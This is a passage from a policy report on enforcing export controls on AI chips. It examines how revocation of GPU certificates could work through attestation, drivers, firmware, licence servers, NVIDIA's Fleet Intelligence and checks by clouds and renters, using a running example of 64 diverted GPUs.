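Some of the organisations most interested in confidential computing keep their machines air-gapped (cut off from outside networks). A verifier there can't reach the OCSP server, so its query times out and attestation fails even for a lawful GPU. Moving the verifier on site doesn't solve this by itself. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a verifier that does the comparison locally but still gets the reference measurements and certificate status from NVIDIA.

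NVIDIA's Trust Outpost software stores both kinds of data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* presents it as suitable for air-gapped systems and for sites with strict rules about where their data may go. Anjuna, a confidential computing company, has a similar arrangement for AMD processors. Its *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* explains that the operator loads the revocation list into the verifier's cache in advance, so the verifier needs no outside connection.

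A stored answer can't contain a random number that the verifier has just chosen, so the verifier has to judge the answer's freshness by its dates. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* can keep an answer until its next-update time or a limit set by the user, whichever comes first. If answers lasted one day, a connected site would learn of a hold within about a day. An air-gapped site would need someone to bring in new answers every day, or its lawful GPUs would start to fail attestation as well. Its operator would prefer answers that last longer, but those would also let a held chip keep passing for longer.

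Under the licence terms, customers who store NVIDIA's data while serving others must promptly tell their users about anything NVIDIA revokes, and must publish how often they update their copies. They may not stop users from going directly to NVIDIA, so a user who suspects an answer is stale can check it. The terms set no maximum age for a stored copy.

Who runs the store matters more than how old the copy may be. In a second version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, written for virtual machines, the model's owner loads its keys into a key service on the premises where the model will run. This suits an honest customer who wants to work without an internet connection. But if the customer holds diverted chips, the service that should refuse them is in the customer's own building and on its network. A model owner worried about diversion would do better to run the verifier and the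 key service itself, and send only the encrypted weights in advance.

### Intel's combined check

Intel's Trust Authority service can check a server's processor and its GPUs in a single request. Intel verifies the processor and relies on NVIDIA to verify the GPUs. Intel prefers this combined check because a GPU can't provide a complete confidential environment alone. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys to create an encrypted link, and the processor's evidence shows what software the virtual machine is running.

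The combined check should also make it harder to pass the test with a borrowed, clean GPU and then run the model on a held one. A GPU-only check proves that a genuine, unrevoked GPU signed the report, but not that the machine receiving the key will use that GPU. The combined check lets the customer require software that tests the GPU and sends the decrypted model only to that GPU.

Intel's check depends on NVIDIA's service, so Intel issues no token when that service is down. If the service is slow, the random number may expire before the answer arrives. Intel advises customers to have their software retry. A short outage would therefore delay new jobs on lawful machines but wouldn't interrupt a model that had passed its check at startup. This seems a minor drawback of hard-fail. More frequent checks would make outages more disruptive, unless the software allowed a few hours' grace after a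 failed attempt.

Trust Authority can instead use a local verifier, which compares the GPU's measurements without calling NVIDIA's attestation service. The verifier still gets reference measurements and OCSP status from NVIDIA, so a hold should reach it. Intel notes that its error handling doesn't yet match the NVIDIA service's. Before relying on the local verifier to catch diverted chips, a customer should test how it handles a revoked device certificate and a missing OCSP response.

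An attestation token should not stay valid much longer than the evidence behind it. The token in Intel's combined example is valid for five minutes, which leaves little time to reuse it after a chip is put on hold.

### What the maker could learn from a check

A CA could see from OCSP queries who was visiting which website. This was a privacy flaw, but the same kind of leak could help investigators trying to trace diverted chips. Under its licence terms, NVIDIA may collect a customer's internet address and the certificates that uniquely identify a GPU. If one of the 64 held GPUs sent an attestation request, NVIDIA could notice it and might learn roughly where it came from.

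The lead could easily be poor. A request sent through Intel may show Intel's address rather than the holder's, and a verifier that uses stored answers may send no query at all. An account could reveal more than an address. NVIDIA announced that users would need an account key for its attestation services from August 2025, although the key is still optional in Intel's guide of June 2026. It is also unclear whether NVIDIA could use the data to trace smuggled chips. The terms permit collection to provide the service and for "security, debugging and troubleshooting purposes", and tracing fits "security" only loosely.

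### Android's public list

The closest working precedent is in Android phones, which can produce a certificate attesting to the security of their hardware and software. App developers can check this certificate before trusting a phone. Manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later must install an attestation key that Google provides. Google first put the address of a revocation list in each certificate, but found both revocation lists and the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) too inflexible.

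*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) describes a single public web address where anyone can download a list of all invalid attestation keys. The list marks each key as either "revoked", which is permanent, or "suspended", which is temporary. It also gives one of four reasons: a compromised key, a compromised certificate authority, a superseded key or a software flaw.

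A chipmaker could copy most of this. The suspended state works like a certificate hold, and a public list lets a relying party check a device without telling the maker which one. Suspension could also be more precise for GPUs than for Android phones. Google supplies Android's keys in batches, and many phones share each key, so suspending a key affects all of them. Each GPU has its own device certificate, so the maker could suspend only the 64 that are missing.

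But the list works only if developers choose to check it. A phone with a suspended key still makes calls, opens web pages, and runs any app whose developer never fetches the list. The maker of a banking app has good reason to check, because someone with a stolen attestation key could fake a phone's security report, but the maker of a weather app has almost none. GPU customers would probably divide similarly, with owners of valuable secrets checking carefully and most others not checking at all. Google's four reasons for listing a key, like the standard reasons for revoking certificates, include neither theft nor diversion of the device.

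### No known revocation for diversion

There is no public record of NVIDIA or any other chipmaker revoking a chip's certificate because the chip was diverted. NVIDIA's documents describe revocation as a security measure. They advise customers to replace a revoked GPU, which makes sense if the chip is compromised but not if the customer smuggled it. In its licence terms, NVIDIA likewise expects customers to pass on news of a revocation with instructions for fixing any security problem.

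The technical obstacles to a first case look small. The OCSP service already reports the status of individual device certificates, and NVIDIA's result format can record a hold and its reason. The maker would need to know which certificates belong to the missing servers and be willing to act. It is harder to predict how relying parties would react to a hold on a GPU with nothing wrong with it. Some might treat it as a false alarm and make an exception, particularly if they had only seen holds used to label early-access drivers.

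Outsiders also have to trust much of NVIDIA's confidential computing system without checking it, because it is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. Research published in 2025 on physical attacks has further weakened confidence in attestation keys, which matters here because the holder of a diverted chip has physical access to it.

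The largest limit of these checkpoints is that operators can use GPUs without going through them. Attestation is mostly used in confidential computing, which an operator has to set up deliberately and which needs a paid licence for commercial use. A company that trains its own models on its own GPUs, or runs a model whose weights anyone can download, already has the data and weights it needs, so it doesn't need anyone to release a key. The holder of the 64 GPUs could do either for years without sending an attestation report.

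## Drivers, firmware updates and licence servers as enforcers

The holder of a diverted GPU can use it without attestation but not without a driver. The driver starts the chip, allocates its memory and passes it work from the computer's programs. NVIDIA writes the driver for its GPUs and releases new versions every few months, so it could add a revocation check that would apply even to holders who never request an attestation. But the driver runs on the holder's computer, and the holder chooses which version to install.

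### Which way the checks run today

Some of the software in the driver package runs on the GPU. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a processor inside some GPUs that handles start-up and management tasks, using firmware files that come with the driver. Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 starts this processor. The driver loads the files into the computer's memory and passes the first file's location to a security processor on the chip. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on that file and runs it. That file's code then checks the main firmware. If someone has altered either file, the chip won't run it.

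The chip therefore checks NVIDIA's software, but no step in this sequence checks whether NVIDIA has revoked the chip's identity. The driver gives a verifier three of the five certificates in the GPU's chain, and the chip provides the other two. But the verifier makes the OCSP queries, and it replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own in case someone has tampered with the driver. A revoked GPU therefore starts normally on a computer with no verifier.

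Holders can also change much of the driver. For Linux, NVIDIA publishes the source code of the kernel modules, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and explains how to build them. According to NVIDIA, Blackwell and later GPUs work only with this open version. If NVIDIA put a revocation check in these modules, a competent programmer could delete it and rebuild the driver. Other parts of the driver are closed, including the libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general-purpose programs on GPUs. A check in those libraries would be harder to remove, but a holder could still tamper with them. The signed firmware is the safest place for a check, because the chip rejects altered copies.

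### What a revocation check would need

A check needs a source of revocation data, a rule for what to do when that data is missing, and something that stops the holder from staying on an older version without the check.

The driver could query the OCSP server each time it starts to check whether the GPU's certificate has been revoked, but the holder could block the query. If the driver soft-fails, meaning it runs the GPU when it gets no reply, the revoked GPU would start, while a driver that hard-fails by refusing to run without a reply would also stop lawful GPUs on air-gapped sites.

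NVIDIA could avoid the query by putting the revocation list inside the signed firmware, much as Google sends its list to Chrome in advance. The firmware would check the list for its own chip's certificate and refuse to start if the certificate was there. Listing every chip in Epoch AI's median estimate would take 18 MB, which looks manageable because the firmware for three generations of NVIDIA's consumer cards already totals 62 MB, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. NVIDIA has announced nothing like this design.

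A built-in list would be less current than an online one. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes quarterly bug fixes and security updates for production drivers, the versions meant for everyday use. If NVIDIA updated the list only in those releases, a revocation could wait about 90 days to be published. With 60 days for detection and 10 for the decision, the 64 missing GPUs could run for about 160 days even if their holder installed every update immediately.

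The holder of a diverted chip has no reason to install firmware that contains the revocation list. Firmware that NVIDIA signed before adding the list would still have a valid signature, so the chip should accept it. NVIDIA could write new firmware that blocks a return to old versions, but the block would take effect only after the holder installed that firmware.

If NVIDIA included the check in the first driver for a new generation of chips, the holder would have no earlier driver to go back to. For GPUs already in use, the main pressure to update is that new programs may eventually require a newer driver.

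### Withholding updates

NVIDIA could also leave the driver unchanged and refuse to supply updates to the holders of diverted chips. Companies have tried this with whole countries. Intel blocked driver downloads in Russia in 2022 and restored them later that year (Alcorn, 2023, *Intel quietly resumes Russia support, unblocks software downloads*). Intel said access to driver updates was part of its warranty obligations. Microsoft blocked Windows updates and security patches in Russia in September 2022, according to TechSpot, but Windows 11 updates were available again by January 2023.

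NVIDIA's driver downloads failed in Russia and Belarus on 23 October 2024 and worked again the next day. *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates* (Volokita, 2024) noted that users could still download the files through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (www1.ru, 2024) attributed the failure to a probable technical error, and NVIDIA did not comment. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what NVIDIA would do on purpose, but it shows how easily people can get around a location-based block.

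Blocking updates to particular chips would be weaker still, because every customer downloads the same files. NVIDIA offers its compute drivers on an ordinary download page, according to its *vGPU FAQ*, and it publishes signed firmware in a public Linux collection. Even if NVIDIA restricted access to both, one lawful customer could share a new driver with everyone else. Preventing that would take something close to an operating licence, with NVIDIA issuing signed permissions that each name a particular chip and future firmware requiring one for every update.

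### How NVIDIA's licence server works

NVIDIA already runs a system that slows GPUs when customers lack a licence. It covers virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one physical chip, such as an H100, or give a single machine all of it. Each virtual machine requests a licence when it starts, keeps it while running and returns it on shutdown. The driver reads the licence server's address from a configuration file, which is digitally signed so that nobody can change the address unnoticed.

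NVIDIA's *Licensing* says that a virtual machine using a virtual GPU for AI or other computing runs at full capability for 20 minutes without a licence. Its computing performance then drops to an idle level, and returns to full as soon as it gets a licence. If a licensed machine loses contact with the server, it slows down after a grace period of seven days by default, so someone who blocks the connection gains only a week. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* gives an older schedule for its virtual graphics products, in which unlicensed programs that use CUDA slow down after 20 minutes and stop working after 24 hours.

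Suppose the holder of the 64 GPUs rents them out as virtual GPUs and gets licences from NVIDIA's cloud server. On day 70 NVIDIA puts the certificates on hold and refuses to renew the licences. If the software treats a refusal like a lost connection and allows the same grace period, the GPUs will slow to an idle level by day 77. Without the grace period, they would slow sooner. The licence in NVIDIA's sample output expires the next day.

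NVIDIA would first have to change its licensing system, because its licences depend on what a customer has bought rather than on a chip's certificate. In the sample output, taken from inside a virtual machine, the GPU's serial number is "N/A". To refuse a particular chip, the licence server would need a trustworthy way to identify the physical chip beneath the virtual one. NVIDIA could more easily refuse the customer's whole account, but a smuggler might hold licences in another company's name.

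A holder can also run the licence server on its own premises. NVIDIA describes this version as "fully disconnected" from its licensing portal, and the customer loads the licence files by hand. Files from recent releases are valid for three years after download. If the holder downloaded them just before NVIDIA discovered the diversion, NVIDIA's refusal to issue new ones might have no effect for almost three years. NVIDIA also offers licences tied to a single machine for customers without a network connection.

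The largest gap is that most large AI jobs don't need virtual GPUs. A company training a model usually wants whole chips and can run its programs directly on the server. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clusters, lists no licence enforcement for ordinary CUDA programs on such "bare metal" servers, or for virtual machines that have direct control of a whole GPU. Some of NVIDIA's other software requires a paid licence on these servers, but NVIDIA relies on the contract to enforce it, and a contract probably won't deter a smuggler who has already broken export law.

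### FTDI's driver and the mining limit

Chipmakers have used drivers against unwanted hardware before. FTDI, a Scottish company, makes chips that let devices with older serial connections plug into a computer's USB port. In 2014 it released a driver that detected counterfeits and set their product number to zero, after which Windows, OS X and Linux no longer recognised them. Windows Update delivered the driver to users automatically. Many did not know their devices contained counterfeits, according to the headline of Consumerist's *Windows Update Breaking Counterfeit Computer Chips* (2014).

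FTDI withdrew the driver within days of the first complaints and promised a version that would reject counterfeits without damaging users' hardware, according to The Register's *FTDI yanks chip-bricking driver from Windows Update, vows to fight on* (2014). The affected versions dated from late August (Hackaday, 2014), so they had been out for about two months. A later driver left the counterfeits connected but replaced their data with the words "NON GENUINE DEVICE FOUND!". Hackaday (2016) warned that these updates might cause medical and industrial devices to fail.

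A GPU check could identify its targets much more precisely, because each chip has its own certificate. But the certificate doesn't show whether the present owner knew about the diversion. A university might buy used servers from a reseller and not learn that they had been smuggled until an update stopped them from working. The maker could also put the wrong chips on the revocation list. FTDI's experience suggests that a driver should at least leave the chip unaltered, so that the owner can get it working again by reinstalling an older driver.

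NVIDIA's attempt to discourage cryptocurrency mining failed in a different way. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with software that halved its speed at mining Ethereum. The card checked signatures on its drivers and start-up firmware to keep miners from removing the limit. The next month NVIDIA itself released a developer driver that lacked part of the limiting code. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explained that the cards accepted this driver because NVIDIA had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, so NVIDIA could withdraw the download but couldn't stop miners from sharing copies.

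The damage was partial because the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked. Miners later found other ways around the limit. After Ethereum stopped using GPU mining in September 2022, NVIDIA removed the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reported that some miners had called it "pointless".

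Until the mistaken release, Smith noted, every driver for the RTX 3060 had included the limit. NVIDIA wouldn't have that advantage with existing data-centre GPUs. Years of signed H100 drivers already exist without a revocation check, so the holder of an H100 could use one of those instead of waiting for NVIDIA to release one by mistake.

### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

A kill switch is a built-in control that lets someone disable a device remotely. NVIDIA published its objections to kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, when US politicians were proposing to track or disable exported chips and Chinese regulators were questioning the company about possible hidden controls. It argued that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that criminals or hostile governments could exploit, and that customers would stop trusting American technology.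 NVIDIA's GPUs are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so anyone who stole the control could disrupt those systems as well as smuggled chips.

NVIDIA cited the Clipper Chip as a historical example. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read encrypted messages. Researchers found flaws in it, and the built-in government access damaged users' confidence. NVIDIA also rejected a comparison with the feature that lets people erase a lost phone remotely, because the phone's owner controls that feature. It argued that a GPU kill switch would be like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it had sold.

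In December 2025 NVIDIA presented software for monitoring a customer's fleet of GPUs. Customers choose whether to install it, and the part that runs on their servers is due to be open source. NVIDIA says the software sends information about the GPUs to a cloud service but can't change how they work, and it repeated that its chips have no kill switches. Wccftech reported that the software can indicate which country a chip is in. TechSpot doubted that the software would do much against smuggling, because customers can decline to install it.

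### The case for a narrow check

A revocation check in the driver could avoid some of these dangers, and it would not require a backdoor in the chip. NVIDIA could publish the revocation rule and the list of revoked chips, apply the check only to accelerators that need an export licence, and run it only at start-up so that it never interrupted a job. A hold would be reversible, and a wrongly listed owner could go back to an older driver while NVIDIA corrected the mistake.

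NVIDIA's licence server can reduce a virtual GPU to an idle level over an unpaid licence, which also weakens any claim that a maker's software should never restrict a customer's GPU. NVIDIA could reply that its customers agreed to those terms, and its August statement objects specifically to controls that work "without user knowledge and consent". A maker could also put a revocation rule in its terms of sale. The first buyer would then have agreed to it, but a third-hand buyer might never have seen it.

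The risk of a single point of failure is harder to address. Anyone who could sign a false revocation list could stop lawful GPUs from restarting with the new driver. NVIDIA could require two separately held keys to sign each list and limit how many chips one release could add, which would reduce the possible damage but not remove it. Foreign customers might still buy from someone else because they worry that the US government would order NVIDIA to list their chips during a dispute, even if no such order ever came.

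NVIDIA's argument seems strong against a hidden or permanent switch, but weaker against a published revocation list in a driver that owners can replace. However, smugglers could also go back to an older driver, so making the check safer in this way makes it less effective against diversion.

### Is refusing an update the same as disabling a chip?

A chip denied an update can still do everything it could before, unlike a disabled chip. Makers regularly stop updating old products, and few people regard this as a kill switch. For example, Notebookcheck's *Nvidia confirms upcoming end of driver support* reported that NVIDIA's R580 driver series is the last to support three older generations of GPU.

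When a driver refuses to load on a revoked chip, a holder who can reinstall the previous version loses only the new one, much as if the update had been withheld. The refusal disables the chip if the old version expires, or if the new one makes a lasting change to the chip, as FTDI's driver did.

The distinction is less clear for security updates. A GPU without them may be open to attack, which could harm people who had no part in the diversion, such as patients whose records are on the server. In its August statement, NVIDIA counts "timely patching" as part of responsible computing. A maker could keep supplying security fixes and withhold only new features, but it would have to maintain a separate version for chips it believed were diverted. US export rules also bar companies from knowingly servicing diverted items, so the maker may have little choice but to withhold security fixes too.

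### The 64 GPUs on a frozen driver

To gauge the effect of withholding updates, suppose that from the end of 2026 NVIDIA manages to keep every new driver from the holder of the 64 GPUs. The servers run R580, which NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists as a long-term branch supported until June 2028. NVIDIA releases about two production branches a year.

The last column below shows how many up-to-date GPUs would do the same work as the 64 frozen ones if new software made other GPUs 10% faster each year. After *t* years the figure is 64/1.1^*t*. The 10% is illustrative, and the real gain could be larger or smaller.

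| Time frozen | Production branches missed | Support for R580 | Equivalent up-to-date GPUs |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 year | 2 | Continues for lawful users | 58 |
| 2 years | 4 | Ended six months earlier | 53 |
| 3 years | 6 | Ended 18 months earlier | 48 |

In the first year the holder would miss the fixes that lawful R580 users receive, but the programs and models already on the servers would keep working. Missing security updates would matter if the holder rented the GPUs to strangers, but much less on a private cluster with no internet connection.

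During the second year, lawful users would have to move to a newer branch to keep getting fixes. The frozen servers might also have trouble with new versions of CUDA. By default, the R535 branch from 2023 supports CUDA only up to version 12, while R580, from 2025, supports version 13. If NVIDIA keeps a similar pace, software written for the next major version could appear by the end of 2028. NVIDIA offers a compatibility package that lets some older drivers run newer CUDA versions, so the holder might get around this too.

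By the third year, developers of popular AI libraries might have stopped testing their software with R580, and a new model might depend on features found only in later releases. This is conjecture, because NVIDIA's schedules show which drivers it will support, but nobody has published a measurement of how quickly a frozen GPU cluster loses the ability to run new models. The miners who avoided NVIDIA's updates offer a loose comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* predicted that committed miners would keep their old driver, but that this would become harder as they missed more fixes and features.

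The holder would lose updates that lawful owners can expect for a long time. NVIDIA's 2026 release notes for the R595 branch still list the A100, a chip from 2020. But the holder would still have 48 GPUs' worth of computing after three years, and an existing model would run as well as it did on the first day.

A holder could also pay programmers to adapt new models to the old driver. That work costs about the same for 64 GPUs as for 10,000, so a frozen driver would probably hurt a small reseller more than a large AI company with a diverted cluster.

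## Clouds, hosting firms and customers as enforcers

A maker can stop supplying software for a diverted GPU, but the GPU also needs a building, electricity, a network connection and, if its holder rents it out, paying users. The companies that supply these services, and the users themselves, could check the chip's certificate before doing business with the holder. Whether they would depends mostly on how much they would lose by refusing.

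### Four roles

A cloud owns its GPUs and rents out time on them. A hosting firm owns a data centre and rents space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. A marketplace matches renters with other people's idle GPUs and takes a commission. The customer rents GPU time or buys the chips. One company can have several roles. For example, a cloud can keep its servers in another firm's building and list the spare ones on a marketplace.

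| Role | When it could check | What it could refuse | What refusal would cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | On delivery, at installation, then daily | To pay the seller, or to run the chip | A delay before payment; the chip's value afterwards |
| Hosting firm | At installation and at contract renewal | Space, power and a network connection | The tenant's rent |
| Marketplace | At listing and before each rental | To list the chip or pay its owner | Its commission |
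| Customer | Before each rental or purchase | To send work or money | A cheap deal |

A cloud provider can check most easily because it controls its own machines. It can make every GPU sign a fresh report when the servers arrive and every day after that. A hosting firm usually can't log in to its tenants' servers, so it would have to send the tenant a random number and ask for a report from each GPU, signed with that number included. For eight servers with eight GPUs each, it should get back 64 reports with 64 different certificates. Without the random number, a tenant could submit old reports from other GPUs whose certificates are still good, because NVIDIA's command-line verifier accepts reports saved in a file.

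Someone buying used GPUs could ask for the same reports before paying. Otherwise, they may be left with chips that fail attestation and are hard to resell to anyone who checks.

A check on delivery shows only the revocations that the maker has already published. In the running example, where the hold comes on day 70, a cloud that bought the servers on day 30 would have found nothing wrong with them. The cloud would be better protected by a contract that required the seller to refund the price if the maker revoked the chips within, say, a year.

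### Why an owner may prefer not to check

Suppose a cloud has paid $2.5 million for the eight servers without knowing where they came from. If it checks and finds the hold, an honest cloud will stop using the GPUs and lose their value, *V*. If it doesn't check, it loses that value only if someone else discovers the diversion, which has probability *q*. In that case it also suffers a further penalty, *F*, such as a fine or the loss of future supplies. Not checking therefore has an expected cost of *q*(*V* + *F*), and checking is the cheaper choice only if

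*F* > *V*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If a quarter of diversion is detected, which is Epoch AI's middle guess, the penalty would have to exceed three times the value of the GPUs, or $7.5 million. At the low end of Epoch's range, 10%, it would have to exceed $22.5 million. At the high end, 80%, $625,000 would be enough. Better detection would therefore give owners a much stronger reason to check for themselves.

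The calculation leaves out some reasons to check. The cloud might recover its money from the seller, and older GPUs are cheaper to give up. A cloud that has not yet paid has no investment to lose, so even a small risk of a penalty justifies a quick check. But none of this affects a complicit cloud, which already knows where its chips came from and would ignore the result.

Hosting firms and marketplaces have less to lose because they haven't bought the chips. A marketplace that takes a fifth of the rent loses only that fifth when it removes a GPU. However, the owner can move to a rival that doesn't check for revoked identities, so if only one marketplace checks, it may lose business without stopping anyone.

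### Pressure from suppliers, lenders and customers

Chipmakers have leverage over cloud providers that want to grow, because those providers need new chips. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had received instructions to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The halt followed a new US licensing rule and affected honest buyers as well as dishonest ones.

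Cutting off a single operator is harder, as suggested by the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under US investigation over chip smuggling. According to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company went on receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers. NVIDIA's chief executive told a Senate committee on 3 December that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

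Official partner status can also be worth a lot of money. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, has been an NVIDIA Cloud Partner since 2023. Its press release, which LiveNews.co.nz (2026) carried as *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA*, describes a deal that includes revenue sharing, credit support and access to financing. Aolani plans to install 22,000 more GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. Such a company has a strong reason to run whatever checks NVIDIA asks for.

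But partner status is only as reliable as the vetting behind it. Megaspeed became a certified NVIDIA cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a change of ownership. According to McGuire, it had no customers and no experience of running data centres at the time, and it ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

Lenders and insurers could apply pressure too. A lender that accepts GPUs as collateral wants to know that they exist and that it could resell them if the borrower defaulted. It could require a signed report from each GPU before lending and every month afterwards. An insurer could refuse to cover chips whose certificates were on hold when the policy began. Like the cloud, both have the most reason to check before they commit their money.

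Audits raise the chance of discovery, which affects the cloud's decision more than the size of the fine does. Customers with valuable secrets can add pressure by requiring attestation in large contracts.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures

NVIDIA has started to use its position as a supplier to make clouds install a monitoring tool. The tool is Fleet Intelligence, the optional software that NVIDIA presented in December 2025 and released generally in May 2026. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the GPUs' power use, temperature, workload and errors, and the state of the network links, then sends the readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. The agent's source code is public, so operators can see what it collects.

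The agent also obtains a signed report from each GPU, daily or on demand, and sends it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. This attestation works without confidential computing, so it could bring regular checks to many machines that would otherwise never send an attestation report. But NVIDIA supports it only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor GPUs from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but can't attest them.

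The evidence of location is weaker. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", but according to NVIDIA's user guide the operator's own agent supplies the zone label, so the label shows only where the operator says a server is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool also uses communication delays, which set an upper limit on a server's distance because signals take time to travel.

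CSET estimates that this kind of timing is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to tell Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but not one data centre from another in the same city. Well-resourced adversaries could also fake a chip's location. Even an exact location doesn't reveal who is using the chip, since someone in another country may be renting it.

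### The requirement of 30 November 2026

The first reported use of Fleet Intelligence as a condition of doing business came in early November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that computing providers in the region had to register with the tool to become official NVIDIA Cloud Partners.

On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for all non-US neoclouds, the newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. It said that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it would keep visiting customers' sites itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance programme is a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls.

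NVIDIA says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News points out that the company didn't say how many GPUs are in its fleet, so the share covered is unknown. The number is modest compared with others in the industry. Aolani alone expects to have over 48,000 GPUs after its expansion, and Epoch AI's median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is more than four times the number the tool covers.

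NVIDIA has not said when neoclouds must comply, which GPU generations the requirement covers, or what will happen to operators that decline. The requirement also does not cover American companies, which smugglers can buy from. McGuire names Aivres, the US affiliate of a Chinese server maker, as a possible source of the chips Megaspeed received after NVIDIA stopped selling to it.

Operators enrol each server themselves, so a dishonest neocloud could enrol its lawful servers and leave out the rest. NVIDIA could catch this by comparing the enrolled certificates with sales records, if its distributors recorded which GPUs went to which customer.

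For NVIDIA's partners, the requirement comes on top of the new US licensing rule. Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, called that rule "another hurdle" in an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). He worried that it would slow sales to customers who had already passed screening, but he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped get GPUs approved. This suggests that access to new chips can persuade an honest company to accept checks, though it is weak evidence of how companies that can get their chips elsewhere would respond.

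### Does a failed check revoke the certificate?

NVIDIA has not said that it will revoke a chip's certificate if the chip fails a check. Its announcement of the requirement states no consequence for failure, and its description of the tool mentions only dashboards, alerts and reports, so revocation would be a separate decision.

An automatic link would be risky in any case, because a lawful operator could fail the daily check by falling behind on firmware. The check tests whether a GPU's configuration is up to date and free of tampering, so NVIDIA would need to find out why a GPU had failed before treating it as diverted.

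However, a revocation that puts a GPU on hold should make it fail its next daily check. The operator would see the failure on its own dashboard, which could warn a smuggler that NVIDIA had noticed.

Fleet Intelligence could help most by showing NVIDIA sooner that chips have gone missing. Suppose the Malaysian firm in the example is a neocloud that has enrolled its servers, and NVIDIA investigates any server that stops reporting for a week. Detection then takes 7 days instead of 60. The remaining steps still take 18 days (10 for a decision, 1 for publication and 7 for saved copies), so the exposure falls from 78 days to 25. A server that stops reporting may only be under repair, so NVIDIA would still have to ask the operator or send an inspector. NVIDIA has not announced such a rule.

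### The 64 GPUs on a marketplace

Now suppose the 64 GPUs are in Shenzhen, and their holder lists the eight servers on a marketplace as being in Malaysia. A small software firm rents one of the servers on day 75, five days after the hold.

The firm can check the certificates without relying on the holder's network. It chooses a random number on its own laptop, asks the rented server for signed reports containing that number, and copies them back. It then runs the verifier on the laptop, so the holder can't block the query about the certificates' status. The result should show eight genuine GPUs whose certificates are on hold, and the firm can then cancel the rental.

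The firm may have trouble getting the reports. NVIDIA supports attestation for confidential computing only inside a confidential virtual machine, which the holder may not offer. On Blackwell and later GPUs, the firm could try Fleet Intelligence, which is free for cloud tenants as well as owners. But installing it requires administrator rights, and many renters get only a container, a closed-off workspace within the owner's operating system. Neither method works on H100s outside a confidential virtual machine. The firm could refuse any server without a report, but that might exclude many lawful servers too.

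Even if all eight GPUs pass, the firm can't be sure its program is running on them. On an ordinary server, the holder controls the operating system and could forward the request to clean GPUs elsewhere while running the program on held chips. A confidential virtual machine and a combined check of the processor and GPU would make this much harder. The certificates also don't show who owns the GPUs, or whether they are missing from a site nobody has inspected yet.

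The firm could test the claimed location by timing the server's replies. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and Shenzhen is roughly 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur got a reply in 5 milliseconds, the machine that answered could not be in Shenzhen. But the holder could keep the GPUs in China and put a cheap relay in Malaysia to answer the tests.

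One customer's refusal does little harm to the holder, who can rent the server to someone else. A report to the marketplace could do much more harm. If each of the eight servers gets a new renter every week, there will be 32 rentals in four weeks. If each renter has a one-in-ten chance of checking, the chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.9^32, or about 97%. This assumes that renters decide independently and that the check works on these machines.

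The marketplace would still have to act on the report. It could demand fresh reports from all eight servers, remove the servers and withhold payment, but it would lose its commission. It could also run the checks itself every day instead of waiting for a customer to complain. The holder could then rent the GPUs privately to people who don't ask for proof, or keep all 64 for its own work.

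## Why revocation does little against closed private clusters

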